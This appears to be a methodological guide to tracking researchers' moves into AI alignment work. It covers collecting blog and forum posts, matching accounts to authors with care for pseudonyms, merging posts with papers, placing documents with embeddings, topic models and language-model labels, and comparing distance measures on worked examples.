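Company blogs have no shared database, so the analyst has to collect each one separately by listing every post on its index page, saving each post, and copying the authors and date exactly as printed. StampyAI has software that does this for some blogs, including OpenAI's research pages and the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic researchers publish work on the inner workings of models. The software doesn't cover Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog.

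Author lists vary even within one company. Posts on the Alignment Science Blog usually name their authors, while announcements on Anthropic's main website often name only the company. Some posts list the main authors separately from people who gave advice or ran the computers, and others put everyone in one list. The analyst should record these distinctions, because counting every adviser as an author would make many people who only read a draft appear to work on alignment. If a post names nobody, the analyst should leave it unassigned, even if everyone in the field thinks they know who wrote it.

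A blog post may give a full date, only a month, or no date. A month is enough for a yearly panel. If there is no date, the post appeared no later than its first copy in the Internet Archive. When a company redesigns its website, an old post's address and sometimes its displayed date can change, so it's worth saving the page on the first visit.

Coverage also varies by employer. Google DeepMind researchers mostly post informal work on the forums, while OpenAI has its own blog for it, so an analyst who collects only forum posts will find more of DeepMind's informal work than of OpenAI's.

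In mathematics, some papers from 2026 carry a company's name in place of its researchers' names, or list an AI model as an author. A paper signed by a company can't be added to any researcher's trajectory, although somebody probably chose the problem and checked the result. If a paper lists a model beside human authors, the humans are still credited, but their share of the work is harder to judge. A database may also create an author profile for the model, which could look like a very productive researcher who often changes topic. The analyst should remove companies and models from the list of researchers, and mark the affected papers so that a sudden drop in someone's signed output in 2026 isn't mistaken for a loss of interest.

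LessWrong's post editor has special blocks for AI text, with the model's name at the top. The analyst can remove these blocks before measuring a post's topic, but will miss any AI text that authors paste in without a block.

### Matching an account to an author

After collecting the posts, the analyst has to decide which accounts belong to the researchers in the study. If an account links to a personal website that lists a researcher's papers, and the website links back to the account, the account almost certainly belongs to that researcher. A post that introduces and links to "our new paper" is good evidence that the account belongs to one of the paper's authors, but it doesn't show which one.

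A matching name is weaker evidence, for the same reasons as in the databases. On the forums, one person can also have two accounts. In the comments on *History of LessWrong*, Chris Leong pointed out that he was on the list of most prolific authors twice, once under his own name and once as Casebash. The analyst should therefore allow for several accounts per person instead of assuming the best match is the only one.

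When no single clue is decisive, the analyst can combine several with Bayes' rule. The analyst starts with the odds, before looking at any clues, that an account belongs to the researcher. For each clue, the analyst then multiplies the odds by how likely the clue would be if the account were the researcher's, divided by how likely it would be if the account were someone else's.

All the values in this example are hypothetical. Suppose 1,001 accounts write about alignment and exactly one of them is Kim's. For any one account, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. The analyst finds an account with two pieces of evidence:

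- The account shows the name Dana Kim. The chance of this is 95% if the account is hers and 0.1% if it isn't, a ratio of 950.
- A post on the account links to one of her papers as "my paper". The chance of this is 40% if the account is hers and 0.05% if it isn't, a ratio of 800.

The posterior odds are

(1 / 1,000) × 950 × 800 = 760

or 760 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. With the name alone, the odds would have been 0.95 to 1, slightly worse than a coin toss. The name is strong evidence, but there were a thousand other accounts to rule out.

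The calculation assumes that the matching name and the link to a paper are independent evidence. Among accounts that aren't Kim's, those with her name must be no more likely than the rest to link to one of "her" papers. This could easily be false. Suppose the database has merged some papers by a second Dana Kim in machine learning into Kim's profile. Because of the shared name, the second Kim's account will both show the right name and link to a paper in the profile as "my paper".

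If 2% of the accounts with Kim's name that belong to other people contain such a link, the second ratio falls from 800 to 20 (40% divided by 2%). The posterior odds are then 19 to 1, or 95%. Among 2,000 matches, the analyst should expect about 100 mistakes at these odds, compared with about three at 760 to 1. To avoid this, the analyst should estimate the second ratio from accounts that share the researcher's name. This requires checking a sample by hand, because there are rarely enough of these accounts to guess from.

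The final odds also depend on the prior odds, and many researchers have no forum account. If there were only an even chance that Kim had one, the prior odds for each account would be about 1 to 2,000, and the final odds would halve to 380 to 1. Other clues can lower the odds. If the account's owner claimed to be a first-year student in 2021, and Kim has published since 2015, the ratio for that clue is far below 1. The analyst could also compare the subjects of the posts and papers, but this method would be less likely to link people who changed topic to their accounts, the same circular error that affects the databases.

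### Pseudonyms and privacy

One of the most prolific authors in the Kirchner collection is "Diffractor", with 44 articles on the foundations of alignment. Kirchner and colleagues note that the name is an undisclosed pseudonym and do not identify the person behind it. Other analysts should follow their example. People choose pseudonyms for many reasons, such as an employer who disapproves, a history of harassment or a wish to think aloud without consequences, and a study of topic change does not justify overriding that choice.

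Linking a pseudonymous account to a researcher would probably not be difficult. A long posting history contains places, dates, jobs and habits of style, which a language model can easily compare with the researcher's papers. A high posterior probability does not justify making the link. Odds of 760 to 1 mean that the researcher is almost certainly the account's owner, but identifying the owner would still harm them.

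A workable rule is to link an account only if its owner has deliberately made the connection public, for example by showing a real name, linking to a personal website or citing the posts as their own in a paper. An accidental clue in an old comment doesn't count. A pseudonymous account can stay in the study under its own name, as a researcher whose papers are unknown. Some people's moves into alignment will therefore seem later than they were, or won't appear at all, and the analyst can report how many accounts were left unlinked.

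Analysts should take care when linking forum accounts to authors, even if the link is public. The description of *lesswrong 260509* warns that the data may be sensitive, that nobody has removed personal information, and that the posts have no known licence. European data protection law can cover public posts about identifiable people. It is safest to keep the table linking accounts to authors separate from the other data, publish only group results, and remove anyone who asks. Analysts should also drop posts that authors have since deleted, even if an older download still contains them.

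### When a post and a paper are the same work

Many posts have a second life as a paper, and a careless count will include both. These rules cover the usual cases.

| Case | How to count it | Date to use |
|---|---|---|
| A post announces the author's own paper | as part of the paper | the earlier of the two |
| A post summarises the author's own paper | as part of the paper | the earlier of the two |
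| A post later becomes a paper | as one work | the post's, for the people who wrote it |
| Several posts become one paper | as one work | that of the first post with the main idea |
| The same post appears on two sites | as one work | the earlier of the two |
| A post summarises someone else's paper | as commentary, outside the count of works | the post's own |

Without these rules, repeat posts about a single paper can distort a researcher's topic shares for the year. Suppose Kim publishes three reinforcement learning papers and one alignment paper, announces the alignment paper on LessWrong, copies the announcement to the EA Forum, and writes a version for her employer's blog. The data then contain four alignment items and three on reinforcement learning, so her alignment share appears to be 57% instead of 25%.

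Link posts are the easiest announcements to find, because the `url` field contains the address of the linked page. They make up 12% of the posts in *lesswrong 260509*. The analyst can select those that link to arXiv or a company blog and check whether the account owner is one of the authors.

Kirchner and colleagues' own paper and its forum version are a harder pair to match. They have different titles, and the post is a shortened text, so the rules for merging preprints with conference papers wouldn't match them by title. The post does identify the paper by its arXiv number in a footnote, but hand-typed numbers can be wrong. The citation that StampyAI recommends for the same paper has an impossible arXiv number, because the third and fourth digits, which should give the month, are 22. A program should therefore search posts for links and arXiv numbers, then confirm each match by comparing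 authors and text.

The merged record should use the paper's author list. The Kirchner paper has five authors, but *lesswrong 260509* lists only one account per post, so four of them would get no credit for the forum version.

Dating posts that later become papers takes more judgement. Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI reached arXiv more than a year after it first appeared online, so the arXiv date would put it in the wrong year. The earlier date applies only to people who worked on the earlier version. A post on types of Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it) became a paper with a second author who had helped develop the ideas but hadn't written the post. That author should get the paper's date, unless the post already credits them.

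Sometimes a paper contains much more than the forum post that preceded it. If Kim sketches an idea in 600 words in 2020 and publishes two years of experiments on it in 2022, counting them as one work from 2020 would leave 2022 empty in Kim's record. They should count as two works if the paper has a main result that the post lacks. Someone has to read both to decide, so the analyst should record the reason for each decision and have a second person independently judge a sample of the pairs.

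Cross-posts are simpler because the `fmCrosspost` field records whether a post also appears on the partner forum and gives its identifier there. Finding copies from personal blogs requires comparing titles and text. The Kirchner team started downloading Paul Christiano's alignment blogs before realising that the posts they checked were already on the Alignment Forum.

Summaries of other people's work can badly distort a researcher's trajectory. The Kirchner collection includes 420 summaries from one alignment newsletter. If the analyst counted each as original research, the newsletter's writers would seem to have worked on nearly every topic in the field. The analyst can leave the summaries out of the count but still keep them in the data, since someone who spends years summarising alignment papers is clearly interested in alignment.

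## Turning papers and posts into positions in a topic space

To compare a researcher's documents, an analyst must first give each one a position. The position can be a category from a fixed list, membership in a cluster of papers that share references, a mixture of topics, or an embedding. Each kind requires different information about a document, and forum posts often lack some of it.

### Fixed categories

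*Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* took its topics from the subject codes on papers in American Physical Society journals. The first two digits of each code identify one of 67 topics. A paper with the codes 68, 89 and 89 counts as one third topic 68 and two thirds topic 89, and a paper with the codes 02, 05 and 68 counts as one third of each. Averaging the two papers gives 1/3 each for topics 68 and 89, and 1/6 each for topics 02 and 05.

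For each of 14,715 physicists, the study averaged the first eight papers in this way, then the last eight, and compared the two positions. Most physicists had changed little, and larger changes were exponentially rarer. When the study replaced the subjects in each career with random ones, most physicists seemed to change a lot, so real physicists must usually move to neighbouring subjects.

Fixed categories measure such short moves badly. Every complete move between topics gets the same score, however close the topics are, and a move within a topic doesn't register. A fixed list also leaves out any field that appears after the list was made.

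OpenAlex's topics cover every discipline, but before relying on them, an analyst should check which topics it assigns to a hand-picked set of alignment papers. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, released a list of 281 papers from the ACL Anthology that would make a good start, though it needs additions from reinforcement learning and theory. If most of the papers fall under one topic that also holds thousands of ordinary machine learning papers, that topic can't show who has entered alignment. If they are spread over a dozen topics, someone who works only on alignment will seem to change topic constantly.

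Some OpenAlex labels are wrong. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, found a history book under Physics and a text about bacterial infection under Politics. Both examples come from an inspection of selected cases, so they don't show how common such errors are.

### Clusters of papers that share references

Zeng and colleagues needed no list of categories, because they took each physicist's topics from clusters of papers linked by shared references. To find the clusters, they used software that looks for the division of the network with the highest modularity:

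Q = (1/2m) Σ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here m is the number of links in the network, and kᵢ is the number of links paper i has. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if papers i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The last term is 1 if the two papers are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. Since kᵢkⱼ/2m is roughly the number of links to expect between papers i and j by chance, Q is high when clusters contain more links than chance would produce.

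Suppose Kim has three reinforcement learning papers that all share references with one another, three alignment papers that do the same, and a single link between the two groups. Dividing the papers into two groups gives Q = 0.36, while a single cluster gives Q = 0, so the software finds two topics. But if Kim cites the same textbook in all six papers, every paper links to every other. The two-group division then gives Q = −0.1, so the software finds one topic. Weighting each link by the number of shared references could fix this, though it made little difference to the physicists' clusters.

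The physicists' networks had clearer clusters than randomly rewired versions in which each paper kept the same number of links. After Zeng and colleagues discarded clusters of one or two papers, physicists most often had about four clusters left. For half of the physicists, the three largest clusters held more than 70% of their papers. Papers in the same cluster tended to have the same subject codes, which suggests that the clusters correspond to topics as physicists understand them.

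Zeng and colleagues then measured how often two consecutive papers belonged to different clusters. Switching rose until about the twentieth year of a career. The most productive 10% of physicists switched less than average in their first 12 years or so and more than average later. The 10% with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage. Zeng and colleagues conclude that funders should encourage young scientists to stay with their topics. The data support that advice only weakly. As they note, a scientist may switch early because the first topic was too difficult to produce anything.

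Their finding that later generations switch more often held up with a different clustering method, with subject codes instead of clusters, and after they removed papers to which the physicist had probably contributed little. When they shuffled the order of each physicist's papers, the trend disappeared, so growing output alone doesn't explain it. They also built a simulation that produced similar careers. In it, a physicist went back to a randomly chosen earlier paper about 60% of the time instead of continuing from the latest one, and made a longer jump about 20% of the time.

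Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, applied the method to 20,040 scientists. They found that scientists tend to work on varied topics before their most cited period and on fewer topics during it. They got the same result when they identified topics with an embedding of each scientist's network.

Many people who enter alignment have too few papers for this method. Even Zeng and colleagues' check on less prolific physicists required 20 papers each. The method also clusters each researcher's papers separately and doesn't name the clusters, so one researcher's clusters can't be matched with another's. Forum posts rarely have a reference list, so most would be isolated points, which the method discards. An analyst could treat a post's links as references, but a post that links only to other posts would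 still share no references with a paper.

### Topic models

A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of weighted words. Schäfermeier, Stumme and Hanika (2022), in *Mapping Research Trajectories*, used a method called non-negative matrix factorisation. It starts with a large table V of how much each word matters in each document, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

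V ≈ WH

W gives the weight of each word in each topic, and H gives the weight of each topic in each document. No weight is negative, so each document is a sum of topics, which makes the result easy to read. A paper on learning rewards from human choices might be mostly the topic whose top words are "policy", "reinforcement" and "agent", with some of the topic whose top words are "inference", "models" and "bayesian".

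Schäfermeier and colleagues trained the model on papers from 30 machine learning and data mining venues and named the resulting 22 topics by hand. They then applied the model to papers by about 1,000 leading researchers, which placed every researcher in every year on the same 22 axes. To get a researcher's position in a given year, they averaged that year's papers, then averaged the result with those of the two previous years to allow for slow publication.

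This smoothing makes a sudden move look gradual. If Ortiz publishes no alignment papers through 2021 and only alignment papers from 2022 on, the smoothed alignment share is 33% in 2022, 67% in 2023 and 100% in 2024. A rule that dates the move to the first year above one half would put it in 2023 instead of 2022.

A topic model also depends heavily on its training documents. One trained on conference papers may have no alignment topic, and would represent an alignment post as a mixture of whichever topics share its words. Different communities may use different words for one idea, or one word for different ideas. When Dönmez and Falenska ran the same kind of model on their 281 papers, its ten topics broadly matched labels people had assigned. Mismatches often came from papers that left out key terms or used them in different senses.

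### How SPECTER learns from citations

Embeddings depend less on exact words. SPECTER started as SciBERT, a language model that had learned to fill in missing words in scientific papers. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, found that SciBERT gave poor positions for whole papers, because its training had never involved the relations between papers. They trained it further on citations, using sets of three papers: a query paper Q, a paper P⁺ that it cites, and a paper P⁻ that it doesn't cite. The training reduces this quantity:

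L = max(d(Q, P⁺) − d(Q, P⁻) + 1, 0)

Here d is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. If the cited paper is at distance 2 and the uncited one at 2.5, L is 0.5, and training adjusts the model to bring the cited paper closer and move the uncited one further away. Once the uncited paper is at least 1 further away than the cited one, L is 0 and the set no longer affects training.

For each query paper, Cohan and colleagues used three random uncited papers and two harder ones, which the query paper didn't cite but one of its references did. The harder ones are usually somewhat related to the query paper, so the model has to learn finer distinctions. The training data had about 684,000 sets. The trained model needs only a title and abstract, so it can place a paper that nobody has cited yet. It also accepts forum posts, although it was trained only on scientific papers.

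Because of this training, distance in SPECTER partly reflects who cites whom. If alignment researchers and reinforcement learning researchers often cite each other, their papers will tend to be close together, and Kim's move will look short.

SciNCL, a successor, takes its examples from a wider map of citations, where two nearby papers can count as related even if neither cites the other. *SciRepEval* (Singh, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark of 24 tasks and the SPECTER2 models. SPECTER2 has add-on modules called adapters, which give the same paper different embeddings for classification, predicting numbers, similarity ranking and search. This raised the average score by more than 2 points over the best earlier models.

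One of the adapters' training tasks was to identify papers by the same author. This may place each person's papers closer together, which helps with author disambiguation but could hide changes of topic. An analyst measuring topic change can use the base model without adapters, or at least check that the results don't depend on them.

### Which models do best

Most of the small scientific models score close together. On SciRepEval's similarity tasks, Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, measured 79.7 out of 100 for SciNCL, 79.5 for their own best model, 77.4 for SPECTER2 without adapters and 68.8 for SciBERT. *Asymmetric Within-Document Predictive Learning for Scientific Document Representation* (2026) points out that several tests of this kind use citations as the right answer. Such tests favour models trained on citations.

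Larger general-purpose models did better in a test from *Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026). Yoo used citation links to divide 3.58 million papers into subfields, and the larger subfields into narrower research agendas. The table shows how many of the ten papers nearest to a computer science paper belonged to the same group.

| Model | Same subfield | Same research agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding | 57.9% | 27.3% |
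| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 27.8% |
| SPECTER2 | 54.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.8% | 25.0% |

Across eight fields, SPECTER2 was the weakest of the four models on average, even though citations defined the groups. All four were much better at identifying the subfield than the agenda, so embeddings are probably more reliable for detecting that a researcher has entered alignment than for tracking moves within it.

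SPECTER-type models do better in other tests. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) found only small gaps between SPECTER2 and two general models on physics papers. In *SemCSE* (2025), the general model jina-v2 scored higher than the original SPECTER at sorting papers into fields with many labelled examples (47.1 against 42.4), but much lower with very few (11.1 against 26.1). An analyst with a short list of known alignment papers is closer to the case with few examples.

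The choice of model matters most for short distances. Treny Ortega ran ten models on 500,000 papers and found that the models arranged the 26 broad disciplines in much the same way. But two models' lists of the 25 papers nearest to a given paper, drawn from the same discipline and period, had only about 8 papers in common on average. A physicist's move into computer science will probably show up whichever model is used, but a move from reinforcement learning to alignment may not.

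The input text matters about as much as the choice of model. Changing the model replaced 69% of a paper's nearest neighbours, and using only titles replaced 71%. Using only abstracts replaced 22%, so a missing abstract can change a paper's position much more than a missing title.

Raw similarities can also be hard to interpret. *HindSight* (2026) found that SPECTER2 similarities for AI papers fall between 0.91 and 0.98, so a difference of 0.02 can matter. This may be because all the embeddings share a large component. For example, papers at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if the average paper is at (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

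This correction, called centring, can change the conclusions. Treny Ortega compared disciplines by how widely their papers spread. Before centring, at least two models consistently disagreed about which discipline spread more widely in 262 of 325 pairs. Centring reduced this to 151 pairs. An analyst should centre all the documents on one common average and report whether this changes the result.

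### Labels from a language model

Embeddings give documents positions in a topic space but don't name its regions. An analyst can group nearby documents and have a large language model name each group from a sample of its titles. Kirchner and colleagues divided SPECTER embeddings of alignment papers and posts into five clusters and chose the names themselves, after looking at the most prolific authors and most common words in each. They named the clusters agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

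The number of clusters was partly a matter of judgement, and documents in the same cluster did not necessarily share a method or research agenda. A language model will give even a badly mixed cluster a plausible name. The analyst can check the names by giving them to someone who knows nothing else about the clusters and seeing whether that person sorts new titles correctly.

A language model can also mark individual documents as alignment work. The analyst gives it the text and a written definition, and hides the author, date and venue (Jurgens also hid the venue). This should work better than keywords alone. Dönmez and Falenska began with 37,260 abstracts and kept the 1,089 that contained at least two keywords such as "alignment", "value" and "preferences". They removed groups that were clearly about other subjects, which left 790. Three annotators then read these and judged that only 497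 (63%) focused on alignment.

How well a language model agrees with human coders depends on the definition and the documents, so the analyst should measure it on a sample from the study itself. Suppose human coders mark 40 of 200 documents as alignment. The model marks 50, including 32 of those 40. The coders and the model agree on 174 documents, or 87%, which sounds good, but a model that never marked anything would agree on 80%. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance, which is 65% here:

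κ = (0.87 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.63

The model wrongly marked 18 of the 160 non-alignment documents, or about 11%, as alignment work. This is a serious problem for dating a researcher's entry into alignment. If the errors are independent, someone with 20 papers, none of them on alignment, has a 91% chance of at least one false mark. A person should therefore read any paper that would set a researcher's date of entry.

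### When a change of format looks like a change of topic

Kim's 2020 post and her 2022 paper may make the same argument, but the post is chatty, links to other posts and has no abstract. SPECTER and its successors usually accept at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words). More than half of LessWrong posts are longer than that, so these models cut off their ends. If a post starts with an anecdote, the anecdote may take up much of the text that determines the post's position.

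Adding a third number for informality to the earlier toy embedding shows the effect on distance. A reinforcement learning paper is at (4, 1, 0), an alignment paper at (1, 4, 0) and an alignment post at (1, 4, 3). The two papers have a cosine similarity of 0.47. The alignment paper and post have a similarity of 0.81 instead of 1, so the change of format alone produces a distance about a third as large as the distance between the two papers.

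A shared format can also hide a change of topic. A reinforcement learning post at (4, 1, 3) has a similarity of 0.65 to the alignment post because both are informal. The same change therefore looks smaller between two posts than between two papers.

When Kirchner and colleagues embedded Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers together, the posts and papers tended to occupy different regions, with a smooth transition between them. Format could contribute to this difference, but theoretical work is also more common on the forum, so topic must account for some of it. Comparing all posts with all papers can't separate the effects of format and topic.

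Pairs of a post and the paper it became can help separate the effects of topic and format, because the topic stays nearly the same while the format changes. The analyst might collect 100 such pairs, leaving out posts that only announce a paper or copy its abstract, and check whether each post's nearest paper in the whole collection is the one it became. The analyst also compares the distances within pairs with the typical distance between a reinforcement learning paper and an alignment paper. If these distances are similar, a researcher who starts posting will seem to have changed topic.

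In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on summaries of US Supreme Court cases. They used the GIST-large model to find the nearest text to a summary. This was the other summary of the same case 79% of the time when both came from legal sources (LexisNexis and Oyez), but only 31% of the time when one came from LexisNexis and the other from Wikipedia.

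They then applied linear concept erasure, which removes the parts of an embedding that predict its source and changes the rest as little as possible. The LexisNexis–Wikipedia figure rose to 41%, and for a smaller model, E5-small, it rose from 18% to 35%. Most summaries were still not paired with their match. Erasure didn't harm the embeddings in tests on other legal and news texts. Forum posts might behave differently from court summaries, so the analyst needs to repeat the test on them.

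With two sources, erasure removes the format difference by making their average positions the same. This is safe only if both sources cover the same topics, and Fan and colleagues assume in their derivation that source and content are unrelated. Suppose all of someone's papers are on reinforcement learning, at (4, 1, 0), and all their posts are on alignment, at (1, 4, 3). Subtracting the difference between posts and papers, (−3, 3, 3), from the posts moves them to (4, 1, 0), which erases a real change of topic.

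Estimating the difference from pairs, each a paper and its post, avoids this. If an alignment paper is at (1, 4, 0) and its post is at (1, 4, 3), the difference is (0, 0, 3), and subtracting it from every post's position removes the informality and keeps the topic. The analyst should estimate the difference from half of the pairs and test it on the rest. The estimate may still be too small, because posts that become papers probably resembled papers to begin with.

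To put papers and posts in one format, the analyst can have a language model summarise each document in, say, 150 words of plain prose, and then embed the summaries. This deals with differences in length and style, and with missing abstracts. The papers have to be summarised too, because otherwise they would differ in format from the summarised posts. The language model may add current terms that the document doesn't use. If it describes Kim's 2017 paper on robots as "AI safety" when she never used the phrase, she will appear to have entered that field several years earlier than she did.

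**Comparing posts only with posts** needs no correction, but it gives each researcher two separate trajectories, one for papers and one for posts. Kim's posts have all been about alignment, so they show no change of topic on their own, and only the combined record dates her move to 2020. Separate trajectories are still a useful check on a combined one, especially for people who have written both papers and posts for years.

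### One model for every year

All documents in a trajectory need embeddings from the same version of the same model. Two models can represent the same subjects equally well with different numbers. If one year's model places reinforcement learning at (4, 1) and the next year's places it at (1, 4), a researcher who writes the same kind of paper in both years will seem to have moved. Gebhart and Funk trained a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025 and warn that embeddings from different years are not comparable.

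The yearly models are meant to keep later writing from affecting where a paper is placed. Kim's 2017 paper might have seemed to be only about robotics to someone reading it when it came out, but a model trained on text from 2025 may place it near alignment, because later alignment papers discussed similar problems. Her move toward alignment then looks shorter, or seems to start earlier, than it would have to her colleagues at the time.

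An analyst can test for this by measuring the whole trajectory with both an early model and a recent one. The early model need not be much worse, since Gebhart and Funk's model, trained only on text and citations up to 2013, scored 77.4 on the similarity tasks, the same as SPECTER2. But it can't have learned terms that appeared after 2013, so it may misplace recent papers. If both models show a move at about the same date, the move probably doesn't come from the recent model's later training data.

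The same rule applies to topic models and language model labels. The analyst should label every year with one model version and one set of instructions, and save the output. A model with downloadable weights is safer than an online service, because the service's owner can change or withdraw it before the next update of the study.

Even with a fixed model, a researcher who stays in alignment research may appear to move because the field changes. Kirchner and colleagues found that positions in their embedding partly followed publication date. Comparing each researcher with the average alignment document from the same year helps separate a personal change of topic from a shift of the whole field.

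## Measuring how far and how often a researcher moves

Once every document has a position, the analyst can calculate how far each author has moved. Several formulas do this, but they measure different things, so the same career can be a long move by one formula and a short move by another.

An invented researcher, Nadia Haddad, serves as the example for all of these measures. In 2015–2019 she wrote ten documents, eight on reinforcement learning and two on robotics. In 2022–2026 she wrote ten more, two on reinforcement learning, three on robotics and five on alignment. Her shares of reinforcement learning, robotics and alignment therefore changed from p = (0.8, 0.2, 0) to q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

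| Measure | Question it answers | Haddad's value |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | How different are the two mixes, judged mainly by their largest topics? | 0.57 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How well does a document's topic reveal its period? | 0.40 bits |
| Optimal transport | How much work does it take to turn the old mix into the new one? | 0.28 |
| Total path and net displacement | How far did she travel, and how far from the start did she end up? | 1.56 and 0.79 |
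| Radius of gyration | How widely do her documents spread around their centre? | 0.79 |
| Distance from earlier work | How unusual is one new document for her? | 1 for her first alignment paper |

### Comparing two periods

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two averages:

1 − (p · q) / (|p| |q|)

The numerator is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.22. The lengths of the two vectors are √0.68 = 0.825 and √0.38 = 0.616, and their product is 0.508. The similarity is 0.22 / 0.508 = 0.43, and the distance is 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. The same formula works on averaged embeddings.

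Jensen–Shannon divergence works only on shares. It compares each period with the midpoint of the two, m = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25):

JSD = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ)

A topic with a share of zero in a period adds nothing to that period's sum. The sum for the early period is 0.8 log₂(1.6) + 0.2 log₂(0.8) = 0.478. For the late period it is 0.2 log₂(0.4) + 0.3 log₂(1.2) + 0.5 log₂(2) = 0.315. The average of the two sums is 0.40 bits.

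If one of Haddad's twenty documents is drawn at random, the uncertainty about which of the two periods it comes from is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Learning the document's topic removes 0.40 bits of that uncertainty on average. It would remove the whole bit if the two periods had no topic in common.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, but Haddad's two values can't be compared directly, because 0.57 comes from an angle and 0.40 from an amount of information. The measures can even rank two people differently. Suppose someone else spends 60% of both periods on reinforcement learning and moves the other 40% from robotics to alignment. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence, also 0.40 bits after rounding, is slightly higher than Haddad's, but their cosine distance is only 0.31. Cosine distance multiplies shares together, so the large topic this person kept dominates the result. The divergence gives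 more weight to the topic they dropped and the one they took up.

Software packages report the divergence differently. Some give its square root, which for Haddad is 0.63, and some use natural logarithms, which give 0.27. A cosine distance of 0.57 between topic shares also doesn't mean the same as 0.57 between embeddings, since some embedding models place almost all AI papers within 0.1 of one another. Distances can be compared only if they come from the same formula, model and list of topics.

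### Taking account of which topics are close

Neither formula would change if Haddad's third topic were coral ecology instead of alignment. Optimal transport corrects this. The analyst sets a cost Cₖⱼ for moving work from topic k to topic j, and finds the cheapest set of transfers T that turns the old shares into the new ones:

W = min Σ Tₖⱼ Cₖⱼ

Haddad moves 0.6 of her work out of reinforcement learning, 0.1 into robotics and 0.5 into alignment. If reinforcement learning is a distance of 0.3 from robotics and 0.5 from alignment, the total is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.28. If the third topic were coral ecology instead of alignment, at a distance of 1, the total would be 0.53. If every pair of topics is a distance of 1 apart, transport reduces to a simpler measure, total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in share. Haddad's total variation is 0.6 whether the third topic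 is alignment or coral ecology.

Gautheron (2023), in *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, inferred the costs of moving between research areas from the moves themselves. He compared the work of 2,094 high-energy physicists in 2000–2009 and 2015–2019, divided it into 15 areas, and calculated which costs would make the group's actual transfers the least costly. Moving between two areas tended to cost more when fewer physicists knew both (a correlation of 0.76). This supports interpreting them as costs of learning, but his model also used that overlap in expertise as a starting assumption, which may have strengthened the correlation.

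Transport also works directly on embeddings, without topics. Each document in a period gets an equal share of the weight, and each transfer is measured by the distance between the two documents. This can detect changes that leave the average position the same. In the toy embedding, suppose someone writes one reinforcement learning paper at (4, 1) and one alignment paper at (1, 4), and later writes two papers that combine the subjects, both at (2.5, 2.5). The average is (2.5, 2.5) in both periods, so the distance between the averages is zero. The transport distance is 2.12, because each early paper is that far from the later ones.

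### Path, displacement and radius

Two periods can't show whether someone took a detour. With more of them, the analyst can add up the steps between successive averages c₁, c₂, … and compare the total with the straight line from start to finish:

total path L = Σ |cₜ₊₁ − cₜ|

net displacement D = |c_last − c₁|

Suppose that in 2020 and 2021 Haddad worked mostly on robotics, with shares of (0.2, 0.8, 0). Her two steps are 0.85 and 0.71 long, so her total path L is 1.56. Her net displacement D is 0.79, so D/L is 0.51. Without the middle period, her path would be a single step of 0.79 and the ratio would be 1.

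The radius of gyration ignores order. It is the typical distance of a researcher's N documents from their centre:

r = √( (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − x̄|² )

If each of Haddad's twenty documents lies at the corner for its topic, the centre is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the radius is √0.625 = 0.79. Her net displacement has the same value only by coincidence. The radius measures breadth, because it would be the same if she had mixed all three topics in the same proportions from the start and never changed direction.

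Zhang, Liu and Xia (2023), in *Scientists' bounded mobility on the epistemic landscape*, calculated the radius for 180,339 computer scientists with at least ten papers each, and the jump from each paper to the next. Most jumps were short. When they replaced each paper with a random one, both the jumps and the radius grew. Both also grew in a stricter test that changed the places a scientist visited but kept the order and frequency of the visits. Scientists therefore stay within a small area, which frequent returns to a few scattered places would not fully explain.

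The radius also grew with each scientist's number of papers, quickly at first and then more slowly. A professor with 200 papers tends to have a larger radius than a newcomer with ten, so a fair comparison uses the same number of papers from each.

### Distances on flat maps

Zhang and colleagues measured these distances on a flat map, as did *Beyond coauthorship*, the 2026 study of transportation research. Both used UMAP, which places documents on a plane so that near neighbours stay near. Such maps are good for looking at a field, but UMAP has to distort longer distances to fit all the documents on the plane.

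A flat map cannot place four equally different topics at equal distances from one another. If they sit at the corners of a square, a move across the diagonal looks 41% longer than a move along a side, although the real moves are the same length. With hundreds of topics, the distortions are larger and harder to predict. When Zhang and colleagues compared distances on their map with differences in the papers' subject labels, the correlation was 0.67, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

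The transportation study used its map to sort authors into four groups. Stayers had a total path shorter than 15 map units. Drifters travelled further in a fairly straight line, with a ratio of straight-line distance to path length of at least 0.6. The rest had winding paths, and were returners if they ended within 15 units of the start and switchers if they ended further away. The study left out 5,052 of its 8,589 authors because they had only two five-year blocks of work, which always gives a ratio of 1. Of the other 3,537, 53% were stayers, 21% drifters, 19% returners and 7% switchers.

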